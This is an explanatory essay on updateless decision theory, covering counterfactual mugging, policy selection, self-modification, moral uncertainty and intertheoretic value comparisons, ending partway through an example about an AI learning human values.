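# Updateless decision theory and uncertainty about preferences

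## What is updateless decision theory, and why would anyone follow it?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it picks one complete plan based on its initial beliefs and carries out that plan whatever it later observes. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and much of the later work on it comes from people connected with that forum. They were responding to puzzles in which an agent that follows the usual advice (learn what you can, then do what looks best) does worse on average than one that follows a fixed plan.

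The puzzles nearly always take the agent's goals as given. But agents can also be unsure what they ought to value, or which moral theory is right, and hope to find out. This is awkward for an updateless agent, because evidence about values is another observation, and observations do not change the beliefs it uses to judge its plans. Whether such an agent can learn what it values depends on how the theory handles evidence in general.

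### The rule

Decision theorists begin with *possible worlds*, the complete ways things might be. An agent's *prior* gives each world a probability before the agent observes anything. Its *utility function* scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and an option's *expected utility* is its average score across worlds, weighted by their probabilities. In *Bayesian updating*, the standard account of learning, the agent drops the worlds that an observation rules out and scales up the probabilities of the others until they sum to one. A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

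On most theories of choice, an agent observes, updates, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility by its revised probabilities. Such an agent is *updateful*. An updateless agent never revises the probabilities by which it chooses. It looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

where the sum runs over all worlds w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of the way w turns out if the agent follows π. Then it does whatever π prescribes for the observation it has in fact made.

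An updateless agent still responds to evidence, so the name is a little misleading. Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The prior probability of rain is one half, and the forecast is right 80% of the time in either weather. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 6 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Always carrying it has an expected utility of 6, never carrying it 5, carrying it only after a dry forecast 4, and carrying it only after a wet forecast 7. The updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, so it follows the forecast. The updateful agent does too, because carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 after either forecast, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 2 after a wet forecast and 8 after a dry one.

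The two agree because what the agent does after a wet forecast makes no difference to what it gets in worlds where the forecast is dry. The sum over worlds therefore splits into one part for each forecast, and the agent can maximise each part separately. Each part is the updateful agent's calculation multiplied by the probability of that forecast, and multiplying by a positive number does not change which action is best. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives a general proof for statistical decision rules. If a rule is best on average under some prior, the acts it prescribes are also best by the updated beliefs, except perhaps on data that have no chance of occurring. Otherwise, data with some chance of occurring would call for a better act, and switching to it would raise the rule's average.

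That proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the state of the world and the act the agent takes in response to the data it actually sees. This assumption fails in the puzzles that motivate UDT.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts the agent would have paid on tails. Omega now appears, explains this, and says the coin landed tails.

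| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent chooses by the last column and pays the $100. An updateful agent sees that the coin landed tails, gives tails a probability of one, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. But before the toss, the same agent, with the same utility function, would have agreed that paying is the better plan.

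Nesov sets up the problem to rule out easy solutions. The deal happens only once, so the agent can't build a reputation by paying. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it can't commit to paying in advance. Had it known earlier, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, since after tails an updateful agent would rather lose $100 than $1,000. With these stakes, paying is the better policy even if the coin is biased, as long as the probability of heads exceeds 1 in 101.

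An updateless agent does not pay everyone who tells such a story, because its choice depends on what else it thought possible beforehand. A reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. A policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below 99/299, or about 33%. Defenders of paying replied that in the puzzle Omega has appeared and No-mega has not, but an updateless agent judges policies by its prior, and Omega's appearance does not remove No-mega from that prior. A better reply is that the prior should give No-mega little weight.

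How such an agent treats a piece of evidence also depends on the predictor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails, and it lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the deciding toss. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do if it saw those same practice tosses and the deciding toss then came up heads. The agent should then pay only if the probability of heads, given the practice tosses, is below 10/11. Ten practice heads in a row raise that probability to 11/12, so the agent refuses, just as it would if it had updated.

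In the other version, Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Being willing to pay after ten heads in a row therefore improves the agent's prospects in every tails world, including those where the practice tosses came out differently, so the agent pays even after ten heads. Demski and colleagues conclude from the two versions that, in general, an agent treats a branch updatefully if its choice there has a negligible effect on the expected utility of the other branches and on how probable the branches are.

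### Programs and their histories

In the formula for UDT, U(w, π) is the value of world w if the agent follows policy π. But nobody asks the agent for money in the heads world, so we need to explain how the policy makes a difference there.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, answered by treating the agent as a program. The program, S, takes an input X, which contains all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. A possible world is also a program, one that runs S as a subroutine. Choosing Y settles what S returns wherever a world-program calls it with input X. If another program always gives the same output as S on the same input, the choice logically settles that program's output on X too, even if it never calls S. Omega's prediction is one example. In the heads world, Omega calculates what the agent would say on tails, and an accurate calculation must give the same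 answer that the agent gives on tails.

The agent comes with a list of programs it cares about, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, and a utility function on vectors ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. Here E1 is an execution history of P1, meaning a full record of what happens when P1 runs, E2 is a history of P2, and so on. For each possible output Y, a component that Dai called the "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies a probability distribution P_Y over these vectors. The agent returns the output that maximises

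Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

Dai did not explain how the subroutine works. It has to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts the agent has not yet computed, and he listed how to do this as an open problem.

Updateless decision theory defines utility over whole vectors of histories, rather than single histories, so that an agent's preferences about one program can depend on what happens in another. If they don't, the agent needs only a probability for each program and a utility for each history, which gives the sum over worlds above. The vector form becomes important for agents unsure of their values, because it allows preferences that link worlds together.

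Dai wrote out the mugging as a short piece of code. His version swaps the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads, and the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the same figure Nesov gives. Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. At these stakes, paying is better as long as it raises the chance of the prize on tails by more than one percentage point.

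The agent never sets the probability of a world to zero in this procedure. Programs that never call S with the input the agent has received, and don't otherwise depend on S's output, contribute the same amount to every option, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison. Bayesian reasoning emerges from this comparison where it is useful.

In Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The agent wants the highest average score over all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could be drawn.

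A policy here is a mapping from the draws so far to a prediction. The best policy assigns red a probability equal to the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian would reach the same numbers by updating. The updateless agent gets them by finding the policy that scores best across all the orders in which the balls could be drawn, while keeping each order's original probability. The total score in Dai's sample run is about −7.98, and it would be the same in any run, because the colours can come out in 252 equally likely sequences and the logarithm of 1/252 is about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and predicted one half every time would score −10.

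### Choosing the whole policy at once

The fault in Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, was that it looked for the best output for the one input it had received instead of choosing a policy. The expectation was that good individual choices would produce good policies.

Identical copies of an agent can fail to coordinate even when each considers what its choice implies about the other's. Suppose Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks option A or B without communicating with the other. If they pick differently, each gets $10, and if they pick the same, they get nothing. Copy 1 considers A and asks what this implies about copy 2. Perhaps it implies that copy 2, running the same program, also picks A. By symmetry, B would then imply B, and both options are worth nothing. Or perhaps A implies that copy 2 picks B. Then by symmetry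 B implies A, both options are worth $10, and copy 1 may as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so both get nothing.

Demski and colleagues give a version in which the agent loses money because of its beliefs about itself. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenters then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask it to choose again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. The agent knows these payoffs in both rounds. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability g, and treats its own choice as no evidence about that, it values green at 10g and red at 5(1 − g), so it presses red when g is below 1/3. If it expects red from its other self in both rounds, it presses red twice and earns $5 instead of $10.

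In 2010 Dai fixed this with UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs. When the agent receives an input, it considers every mapping before using that input, picks the one with the highest expected utility, and then looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input. With the buttons there are four mappings, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent presses green in both rounds. With the numbered copies, "1 picks A, 2 picks B" and the reverse tie at $10. Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same mapping, and they pick differently because their numbers differ.

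The formal change in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) is small. The mathematical intuition originally took an input and an output, but in the revised version it takes a whole input-output mapping. The search for the best mapping no longer depends on any input, so an agent with a good memory needs to do it only once. However, the search can be very large. Ten possible observations with two actions each give 1,024 mappings, and the number doubles with each further observation.

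The repair also relies on both copies wanting the same thing. When the parties have different preferences, they may rank the mappings differently, and then there is no single best mapping to search for until someone finds a fair way to combine those preferences.

### The case for and against paying

The main argument for UDT is *dynamic consistency*, which means that when a situation arises, an agent makes the choice it would have made for that situation in advance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses one form of this requirement, on which any plan that is rational to choose must also be rational to carry out at each step. Updateful agents violate this requirement in counterfactual mugging, including those that follow the usual forms of the two leading theories: causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks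 them by what outcomes they are evidence for.

An updateful agent that knew a mugging was coming would spend up to $4,950, in expectation, on a device that forced it to pay, overriding its own decision theory. Demski and colleagues regard a theory as in some sense inconsistent if its followers want to replace it. The same problem arises with threats. A state may hope to deter attacks by promising to retaliate, but once an attack has come, retaliation only adds to the harm, so an updateful government will not retaliate. Anyone who can predict this has no reason to fear the promise. An updateless government weighs the harm of retaliating against all the attacks that the policy prevents, and retaliates if the policy prevents enough of them.

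Another argument makes the mugging symmetric to avoid any appearance of sacrifice. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and it then gives $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides gains $9,900 for certain, and an agent that refuses on both gets nothing. But this case does not isolate updatelessness, because an updateful agent that believes it would act alike on both sides also pays. It can treat paying now as evidence that it would have paid on the other side, and so that it will get the prize. To separate the two kinds of agent, the sides have to differ, for example with a price of $200 on tails, so that the agent can no longer assume it would act alike on both.

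The obvious objection is that, in the tails world, the agent hands over $100 even though it knows that the coin landed tails and that no $10,000 is coming. It does so for the benefit of a version of itself that does not exist.

Schwarz makes this point most forcefully in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He criticizes functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, in which the agent asks what would happen if the theory recommended one act or another. He imagines a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and who will never meet another blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, this person should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz finds this absurd. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, because the blackmail has already happened, just as the coin has already landed.

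Schwarz also doubts the usual argument for such agents, that they do better. Among people who already face a blackmailer, those who pay fare much better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count how often each sort of person gets blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that one may count this way, as an engineer might when designing an agent for a whole lifetime. But then which agents do better depends on their environment, and one in which somebody punishes followers of functional decision theory would favour its rivals. An engineer could also get the benefits without a new decision theory, by building an agent with enough pride to refuse blackmail because it prefers shared ruin to submission.

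One of Schwarz's examples tests the idea that an agent's choice extends to people who reason the same way. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used the same decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So he has children and is miserable. Dai's formulation seems to give the same result, provided the father's reasoning was equivalent to the son's. A defender can say that the son's policy is better by his own preferences, since he would probably not exist under the alternative. Schwarz would answer that the son already exists and is only making himself unhappy.

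Much of this carries over to UDT, although an updateless agent has a definite measure of success, which is average utility over the worlds in the prior. The best policy cannot lose by that measure, because the agent used it to choose the policy. This is also why appealing to the measure will not persuade a critic. It assumes that the agent should still judge policies from its earlier point of view after making an observation, which is the point in dispute. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defends the opposite standard, that an agent should do as well as it can in its present situation, even if a series of such choices turns out worse than some other series would have. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

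The argument from consistency is strongest for someone who actually chooses before the outcome is known, such as a person drawing up a contract or designing a machine. It is weaker for the agent in Nesov's story, who hears Omega's explanation only after the toss and so must reconstruct what it would have chosen in advance. The agent must also trust the prior behind that reconstruction, which becomes harder if Omega returns every week to collect on the same toss.

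### Does an updateless agent endorse its own rule?

Supporters of UDT long assumed that its followers, unlike those of other theories, would not want to rewrite themselves, because an agent that already does what it would have committed to seems to have no use for commitments. This was a conjecture, and Demski and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that to their knowledge nobody had published a theorem. Their own paper contains several, which they describe as "mathematical sketches". They call the property *tiling*, after the way a tile repeats across a plane. A feature of an agent tiles if the agent has no motive to change it over time.

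If we assume *policy fairness*, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. The proof matches each policy that includes self-modification with one that has the same outward behaviour but no modification. For example, instead of taking a soldering iron to its own circuits, a robot could pretend to solder and then act as the altered robot would have acted. Policy fairness is the assumption that policies matched in this way have the same expected utility, so a self-modifying policy is never better than its match.

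The fairness assumption excludes Schwarz's environment, in which somebody punishes agents for the theory they follow. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, since otherwise agents could be penalised for staying as they are. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) relies on a similar condition to rank causal above evidential decision theory. The condition is that agents have correct models of their situation and that the theory they follow affects their utility only through the act.

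The proof is short partly because it requires the agent to place so little trust in itself. A UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in a single computation, so it doesn't have to rely on a later self's judgement. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a capable agent cannot work out its response to every situation beforehand and has to think afresh when a situation arises. They therefore return to UDT 1.0, which picks one response at a time while still uncertain about its others. One theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes, in addition to fairness, that the agent never falls into coordination failures like the one with the buttons. They are unhappy with this theorem too, because the agent's trust in itself comes almost entirely from the assumption that its decisions are good.

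In a further theorem, the agent reasons about its own procedure. It knows that its later choices will come from the UDT 1.0 rule, but not which choices they will be, and concludes that it doesn't need to override them. This result is closer to what one would want, but it relies on strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

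Self-endorsement may also fail for reasons that better mathematics will not fix. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, considers two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a successor to act for them. Each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy a bot that never pays, or an updateless agent that follows evidential reasoning. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob deploys an updateless agent, and the two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. Alice's updateless agent would therefore pay, because the expected value of paying is −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, compared with about $0 for refusing.

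But Alice does not want it to pay. Her choice of a successor gives her no evidence about what Bob will choose or what any successor will do. As she sees it, she controls only whether she loses a dollar, not whether Bob's side sends the $10, so she deploys the bot.

In this example, Alice follows ordinary EDT, so the example strictly shows only that followers of EDT would not always turn themselves into updateless agents. But the reasoning seems to apply to an Alice who is already updateless, too. By her own prior, her decision today about whether to rewrite herself may correlate with different people's choices than her later decision about whether to pay. If so, it is a mistake from today's standpoint to let her later self spend money because of correlations that today's decision lacks, and she has a reason to rewrite that later self.

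This conflicts with one of the theorems' premises, so it does not refute them. To prove the more demanding result for UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues assume that forcing a later action by self-modification is worth as much as a policy that already contained the action. The two can differ in value if other agents' choices correlate with the later decision but not with the earlier self-modification. A defender of UDT can reply that outcomes in such a world depend on how the agent arrives at its behaviour rather than on the behaviour itself, and that any result of this type has to exclude this kind of unfairness. That is a reasonable idealisation, but it is less convincing when, say, a person programs an AI to take a certain action instead of leaving the AI to decide on the same action a thousand years later with vastly more computing power. The person's decision probably correlates with those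 of other people and other evolved creatures, and the AI's with those of other AIs. If so, an updateless agent could have good reason to rewrite itself, and one of the main arguments for the theory would hold only in worlds that meet the fairness assumption.

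## What does it mean to be uncertain about one's preferences?

The agent in counterfactual mugging knows that it wants money. But someone who says "I don't know what I want" may be in any of four situations, and evidence helps in only some of them.

Sometimes an unknown fact settles what a person values. An executor wants to divide an estate as the dead man wished, but hasn't found his will. Until she reads it, she can't tell whether it would be good for the piano to go to his niece.

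Moral uncertainty can persist even when a person knows all such facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 and could either eat out or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers, so she divides her *credence*, or degree of belief, between moral theories that give different answers.

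A person's values may also be indeterminate, in which case there is no answer to find. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr considers a diner torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant. A $1 discount at the Taiwanese restaurant leaves her just as torn, although she would certainly rather have the discount than not. Carr models her with two utility functions at once. One gives the Taiwanese restaurant 3 and the Indian restaurant 1, and the other reverses these scores. The discount adds a little to the Taiwanese score on both. If the diner were merely unsure which function was hers, with equal credence in each, both restaurants would have an expected utility of 2, and even the smallest discount would make her prefer the Taiwanese one. Since she remains torn, her condition isn't ordinary uncertainty.

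Finally, values can change. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Laura, who used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it's outrageous. If Laura believes she was mistaken before, she has learned something about morality. If she has just come to care more, then she wasn't wrong before and isn't wrong now, and she couldn't have learned from any evidence beforehand which values were correct.

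### One utility function for several hypotheses

The executor's problem fits into UDT without any change to the theory. Each candidate answer to the question of what an agent ought to value is a *value hypothesis*, with a utility function of its own. The agent can combine them into one function:

U(w) = u_h(w), where h is the value hypothesis that is correct in world w.

To score a world, the agent checks which hypothesis holds there and applies that hypothesis's utility function. The agent is certain about U itself, and its uncertainty about its values becomes uncertainty about which world it is in, which the prior already represents.

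Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* illustrates the device with a deliberately odd agent. Eating cake has a utility of 8 for it in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and 10 in worlds where somebody else did. If the agent gives Oswald's guilt a probability of 90%, cake has an expected utility of 8.2, so it chooses pie if pie is worth 9 in every world. But if it knew who shot Kennedy, it could have pie in the Oswald worlds and cake in the others, for an average of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.1 units of utility to find out, which gives it a reason to read political history. If pie were worth only 7, the agent would eat cake whatever it read, so reading the history would have no value for it.

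Alice's case is harder to fit because the device works only if worlds differ in which hypothesis is correct. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, like truths of arithmetic, hold in every possible world if they hold in any. If so, no two worlds differ in whether utilitarianism (the theory that we should maximise total wellbeing) is true. Carr's formulation avoids this problem by defining utility over pairs of a theory and a world, so that u(t, w) = u_t(w), and spreading the agent's credence over the pairs. Some of these pairs may be impossible in the strictest sense, but the agent can't tell which. Dai's version of UDT already requires something similar, since the agent must assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't yet computed.

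Yudkowsky adds another condition, that some conceivable observation must be able to resolve the uncertainty. Suppose the agent's true utility function depends on a quantum coin that somebody tossed inside a sealed box and then destroyed. If cake is worth 8 on heads and 10 on tails, and the agent can never find out how the coin landed, it will always act as though cake were worth 9. This point is about behaviour, since a person who will never learn which moral theory is true can still be unsure and hedge between theories. But she has no reason to investigate and no value learning to do.

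The usual candidates for evidence about a moral hypothesis are arguments, reactions to imagined cases, and the judgement of people one trusts. Say Alice starts with a credence of 50% that she must donate, and asks a friend who she thinks gets such questions right 80% of the time, whatever the answer is. If the friend tells her to donate, updating raises her credence to 80%. The calculation is as routine as the one for the weather forecast, but the figure for the friend's reliability is partly a moral opinion, because Alice can check her friend's record only against other moral judgements, whereas she could check a forecaster's against the weather. An agent can therefore learn about its values only if its prior already connects hypotheses about them to things it can observe.

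Some philosophers hold a view known as *externalism*, on which what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on her moral beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Podgorski objected in 2020 that if her moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, as described above, ignoring the moral ones can lead her to an act that is certain to be morally worse than an alternative.

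In an invented case, an agent is sure that either Oswald shot Kennedy and theory 1 is correct, or somebody else did and theory 2 is correct, with equal probability. Act B is worth 1 and act A is worth 0 in both cases, so B is certain to be better. But theory 1 also covers worlds where Oswald is innocent, and in those it values A at 10 and B at 0. If theory 1 is in fact true, an externalist who combines it with the agent's beliefs about Oswald will value A at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and so recommend A.

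### Following one theory or averaging over all of them

If moral beliefs do count, the simplest rule is to act on the theory in which one has the most credence and disregard the rest. The philosopher Ted Lockhart named this rule *My Favourite Theory*. Its main rival is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an option on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average over theories, weighted by credence:

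EC(A) = Σ P(T) · c_T(A)

The two rules disagree in an example from *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025). A lottery winner wants to give her money to whoever has the best moral claim on it, and is deciding between an effective malaria charity and her close relatives.

| Option | Impartial theory (credence 0.4) | Family theory (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
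|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| Give to the family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she gives the money to her family. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she gives it to the charity, because the options differ by 990 on the impartial theory and by only 20 on the family theory. The case for averaging is that stakes should count, as they do when people wear seatbelts even though they think a crash is unlikely.

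My Favourite Theory also depends on how a person counts theories. Suppose the lottery winner notices that the family theory comes in two versions, which disagree about cousins, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The impartial theory is now her favourite, so she gives the money to the charity, although her moral outlook has not changed. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, gave it up in 2022 after finding that it can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every theory she takes seriously.

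Averaging also has problems. Many moral codes don't assign numbers to actions. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which forbid coveting a neighbour's wife without giving it a numerical value. A theory with very low credence can also determine the decision if its stakes are high enough, a problem that Makins and others call *swamping*. With the figures in the table, averaging favours the charity whenever the credence in the impartial theory is above 20/1,010, or about 2%. Whether that is an objection depends on what justifies the impartial theory's gap of 990.

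### Comparing units across theories

A moral theory's comparisons of options and gambles can fix the ratios between differences in value, but they leave the unit and the zero point open. For example, if getting B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, then B's value lies halfway between theirs. We can multiply all of the theory's numbers by the same positive factor, or add a constant to them, without changing how it ranks any option or gamble.

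Within one theory this freedom is harmless. Across theories, the constant still makes no difference, provided the choice doesn't affect which theory is correct, because it raises every option equally. But the factor does matter. If we divide the impartial theory's numbers by 100, so that the charity gets 10 and the family 0.1, the theory's advice stays the same in every situation. Yet the expected choiceworthiness of the charity is now 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 and that of the family is 36.04, so the lottery winner should give the money to her relatives. To take the average, we need an *intertheoretic comparison*, a statement of how much one unit of value on one theory is worth in units of another.

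Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, doubts that there is any principled way to compare value between moral theories, even similar-looking ones. Totalism ranks worlds by total happiness, and averagism ranks them by average happiness. Suppose a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, which is now x. The total rises by 6 billion times x, and the average falls by x/2. If we compare these figures directly, an agent should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in averagism, which Hedden calls crazy. Multiplying averagism's values by 12 billion would make the stakes equal in this case. But then totalism would dominate for larger increases in population and averagism for smaller ones, and neither theory gives a reason to put the crossover there.

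Sceptics conclude from such cases that comparisons between theories are always, or almost always, impossible. MacAskill and colleagues think this goes too far, because some comparisons are obvious, even if others are unclear or perhaps impossible. For example, two versions of utilitarianism might differ only in whether animals count. It seems obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both, which gives them a common unit. This seems right for the animal case, but looking for agreement doesn't always produce a single answer. Averagism and totalism agree about worlds with one inhabitant, so we might set their units equal there. They also agree about the relative sizes of the gaps between three two-person worlds, where both people have happiness levels of 10, 4 and 2 respectively. Yet, as Hedden notes, if we match the theories on the one-person worlds, averagism gives these two-person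 worlds values of 10, 4 and 2, while totalism gives them 20, 8 and 4. If we match them on the two-person worlds instead, they disagree about the one-person worlds.

Other proposals ignore the content of the theories and try to treat them equally. Lockhart treated the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size on every theory. In the lottery case, each theory then contributes one point, and the family wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But this rules out by definition the possibility that a decision matters more on one theory than on another. Hedden's example is a chance to create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by the equivalent of a hangnail. We should at least be able to ask whether totalists have more at stake here than averagists. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead equalise the variance of each theory's values over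 all possible options, which allows the stakes to differ between decisions. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be no principled way to weight them. Another approach replaces averaging with bargaining between the theories.

Carr is more hopeful than Hedden about ordinary comparisons of units, which she calls the "easy problem". Her worry is about theories that don't assign precise numbers. She doubts that a plausible theory could only rank options. Such a theory would rank giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not imply that the second gap is bigger than the first. A plausible theory might still leave some values vague, like the diner's, and then we have to represent it by several functions at once.

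To average two vague theories, we need to pair each function from one with a function from the other, but neither theory determines the pairing. In one of Carr's examples, with two acts and equal credence in two theories, one pairing gives act A expected values of 4.5 and 0, and act B values of 1 and 2. Each act has the higher value once, so both are permissible on a common rule for such cases. The other pairing gives A values of 2.5 and 2, and B 1.5 both times, so only A is permissible.

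Carr prefers to do without complete theories and divide one's credence directly between hypotheses about how good or bad an act really is. Alice would ask how likely it is that eating out is fine, slightly wrong or monstrous, and these possibilities already lie on one scale. This works well for someone who thinks about morality case by case, but it is less helpful if she starts out torn between utilitarianism and Kant, since she still has to decide how bad "wrong" would be on each.

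Makins proposes to take the numbers from the agent instead of the theories. The lottery winner should ask how much she would want each option, all things considered, supposing a given theory is true. Supposing the impartial theory is true, she might want to give to the charity to degree 80 and to her family to degree 50. Supposing the family theory is true, the degrees might be 30 and 60. Weighted by her credences, the charity then scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 and the family 56. All four numbers measure the strength of one person's desires, so they are on the same scale. She can do the same with the Ten Commandments, and an improbable theory can't outweigh the others unless she would care enormously if it were true.

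The philosopher Richard Bradley holds that we can compare two desires under the same supposition but not under different ones. Makins replies that people make the second kind of comparison all the time, for instance when they want to go to the beach much more if it's sunny than if it rains. His proposal also suits the single utility function U, which belongs to the agent and needs one scale anyway, but it doesn't provide a standard for how much the agent ought to care. Makins accepts this, because he is asking only how people can best pursue the desires they have. But a thoroughly conscientious person wants to care about each option exactly as much as it matters morally, and she can't learn from his proposal how much that is.

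### Why probability and scale are interchangeable

Jacob Ross defined comparisons between theories by the choices they would make rational. Hedden quotes his example of a diner choosing between a veal cutlet and a veggie wrap. She is torn between traditional morality, on which she should order the veal, and the theory of Peter Singer, a utilitarian who gives great weight to animal suffering. Saying that the difference between the dishes is 100 times as great on Singer's theory means, among other things, that she should order the wrap if and only if her credence in his theory is above 1/101, or about 1%.

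Hedden objects that this is circular. We wanted the comparison in order to find out what the diner should do, and Ross asks us to know that already. But the arithmetic in the example is sound wherever the comparison comes from. Write a(h) for the scale of hypothesis h, the factor by which we multiply its utility function u_h. The expected utility of an option A is then

Σ P(h) · a(h) · u_h(A)

The probability and the scale enter this sum only as a product, so doubling one has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling the other. Since the probabilities must still add up to one, multiplying a theory's scale by k while leaving the other theories alone is equivalent to changing the credence in it from p to kp/(kp + 1 − p). When we divided the impartial theory's numbers by 100, the lottery winner's choices changed exactly as if her credence in it had dropped from 40% to about 0.7%. How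 much influence each moral theory gets therefore depends as much on the choice of units as on the agent's prior.

Evidence doesn't separate credence from scale either. Suppose one agent gives two theories a credence of 50% each, with equal scales. Another gives the first theory a credence of 1/101, but a scale 100 times as large as the second theory's. Both then observe something that is four times as likely if the first theory is correct. The first agent's credence in that theory rises to 80% and the second agent's to about 4%, but the two agents still make the same choices.

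## Can an agent that never updates still learn what it values?

Learning what one values seems to require updating, since it involves raising or lowering one's credence in each value hypothesis as evidence comes in. An updateless agent keeps to its prior, so it seems unable to do this. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski describes how the worry arises for someone who thinks that a superintelligent machine should follow UDT, since it might otherwise want to rewrite itself, and that it should learn human values from evidence, since they are too complicated for people to write down. Even a machine that just believes what people tell it about their wishes counts as a learner here, provided it starts out unsure and can observe something relevant.

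The simplest version of the worry involves a machine that knows that people value either puppies or rainbows and that rainbows are easier to make. Making rainbows has the higher expected utility under the machine's prior. Observations never change that prior, so the machine fills the universe with rainbows even after overwhelming evidence that people value puppies.

A LessWrong writer called cousin_it replied that this is wrong because an updateless agent chooses a policy, which can prescribe puppies after one observation and rainbows after another.

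### Puppies and rainbows

Demski illustrates the reply with a numerical example. In rainbow-world, people value rainbows, so filling the universe with rainbows has a utility of 100 and filling it with puppies has a utility of 0. In puppy-world, filling the universe with puppies has a utility of only 90, because puppies are harder to produce in bulk, and filling it with rainbows has a utility of 0. The prior gives each world a probability of one half. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine can observe enough about people to tell which world it is in.

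| Policy | Rainbow-world | Puppy-world | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
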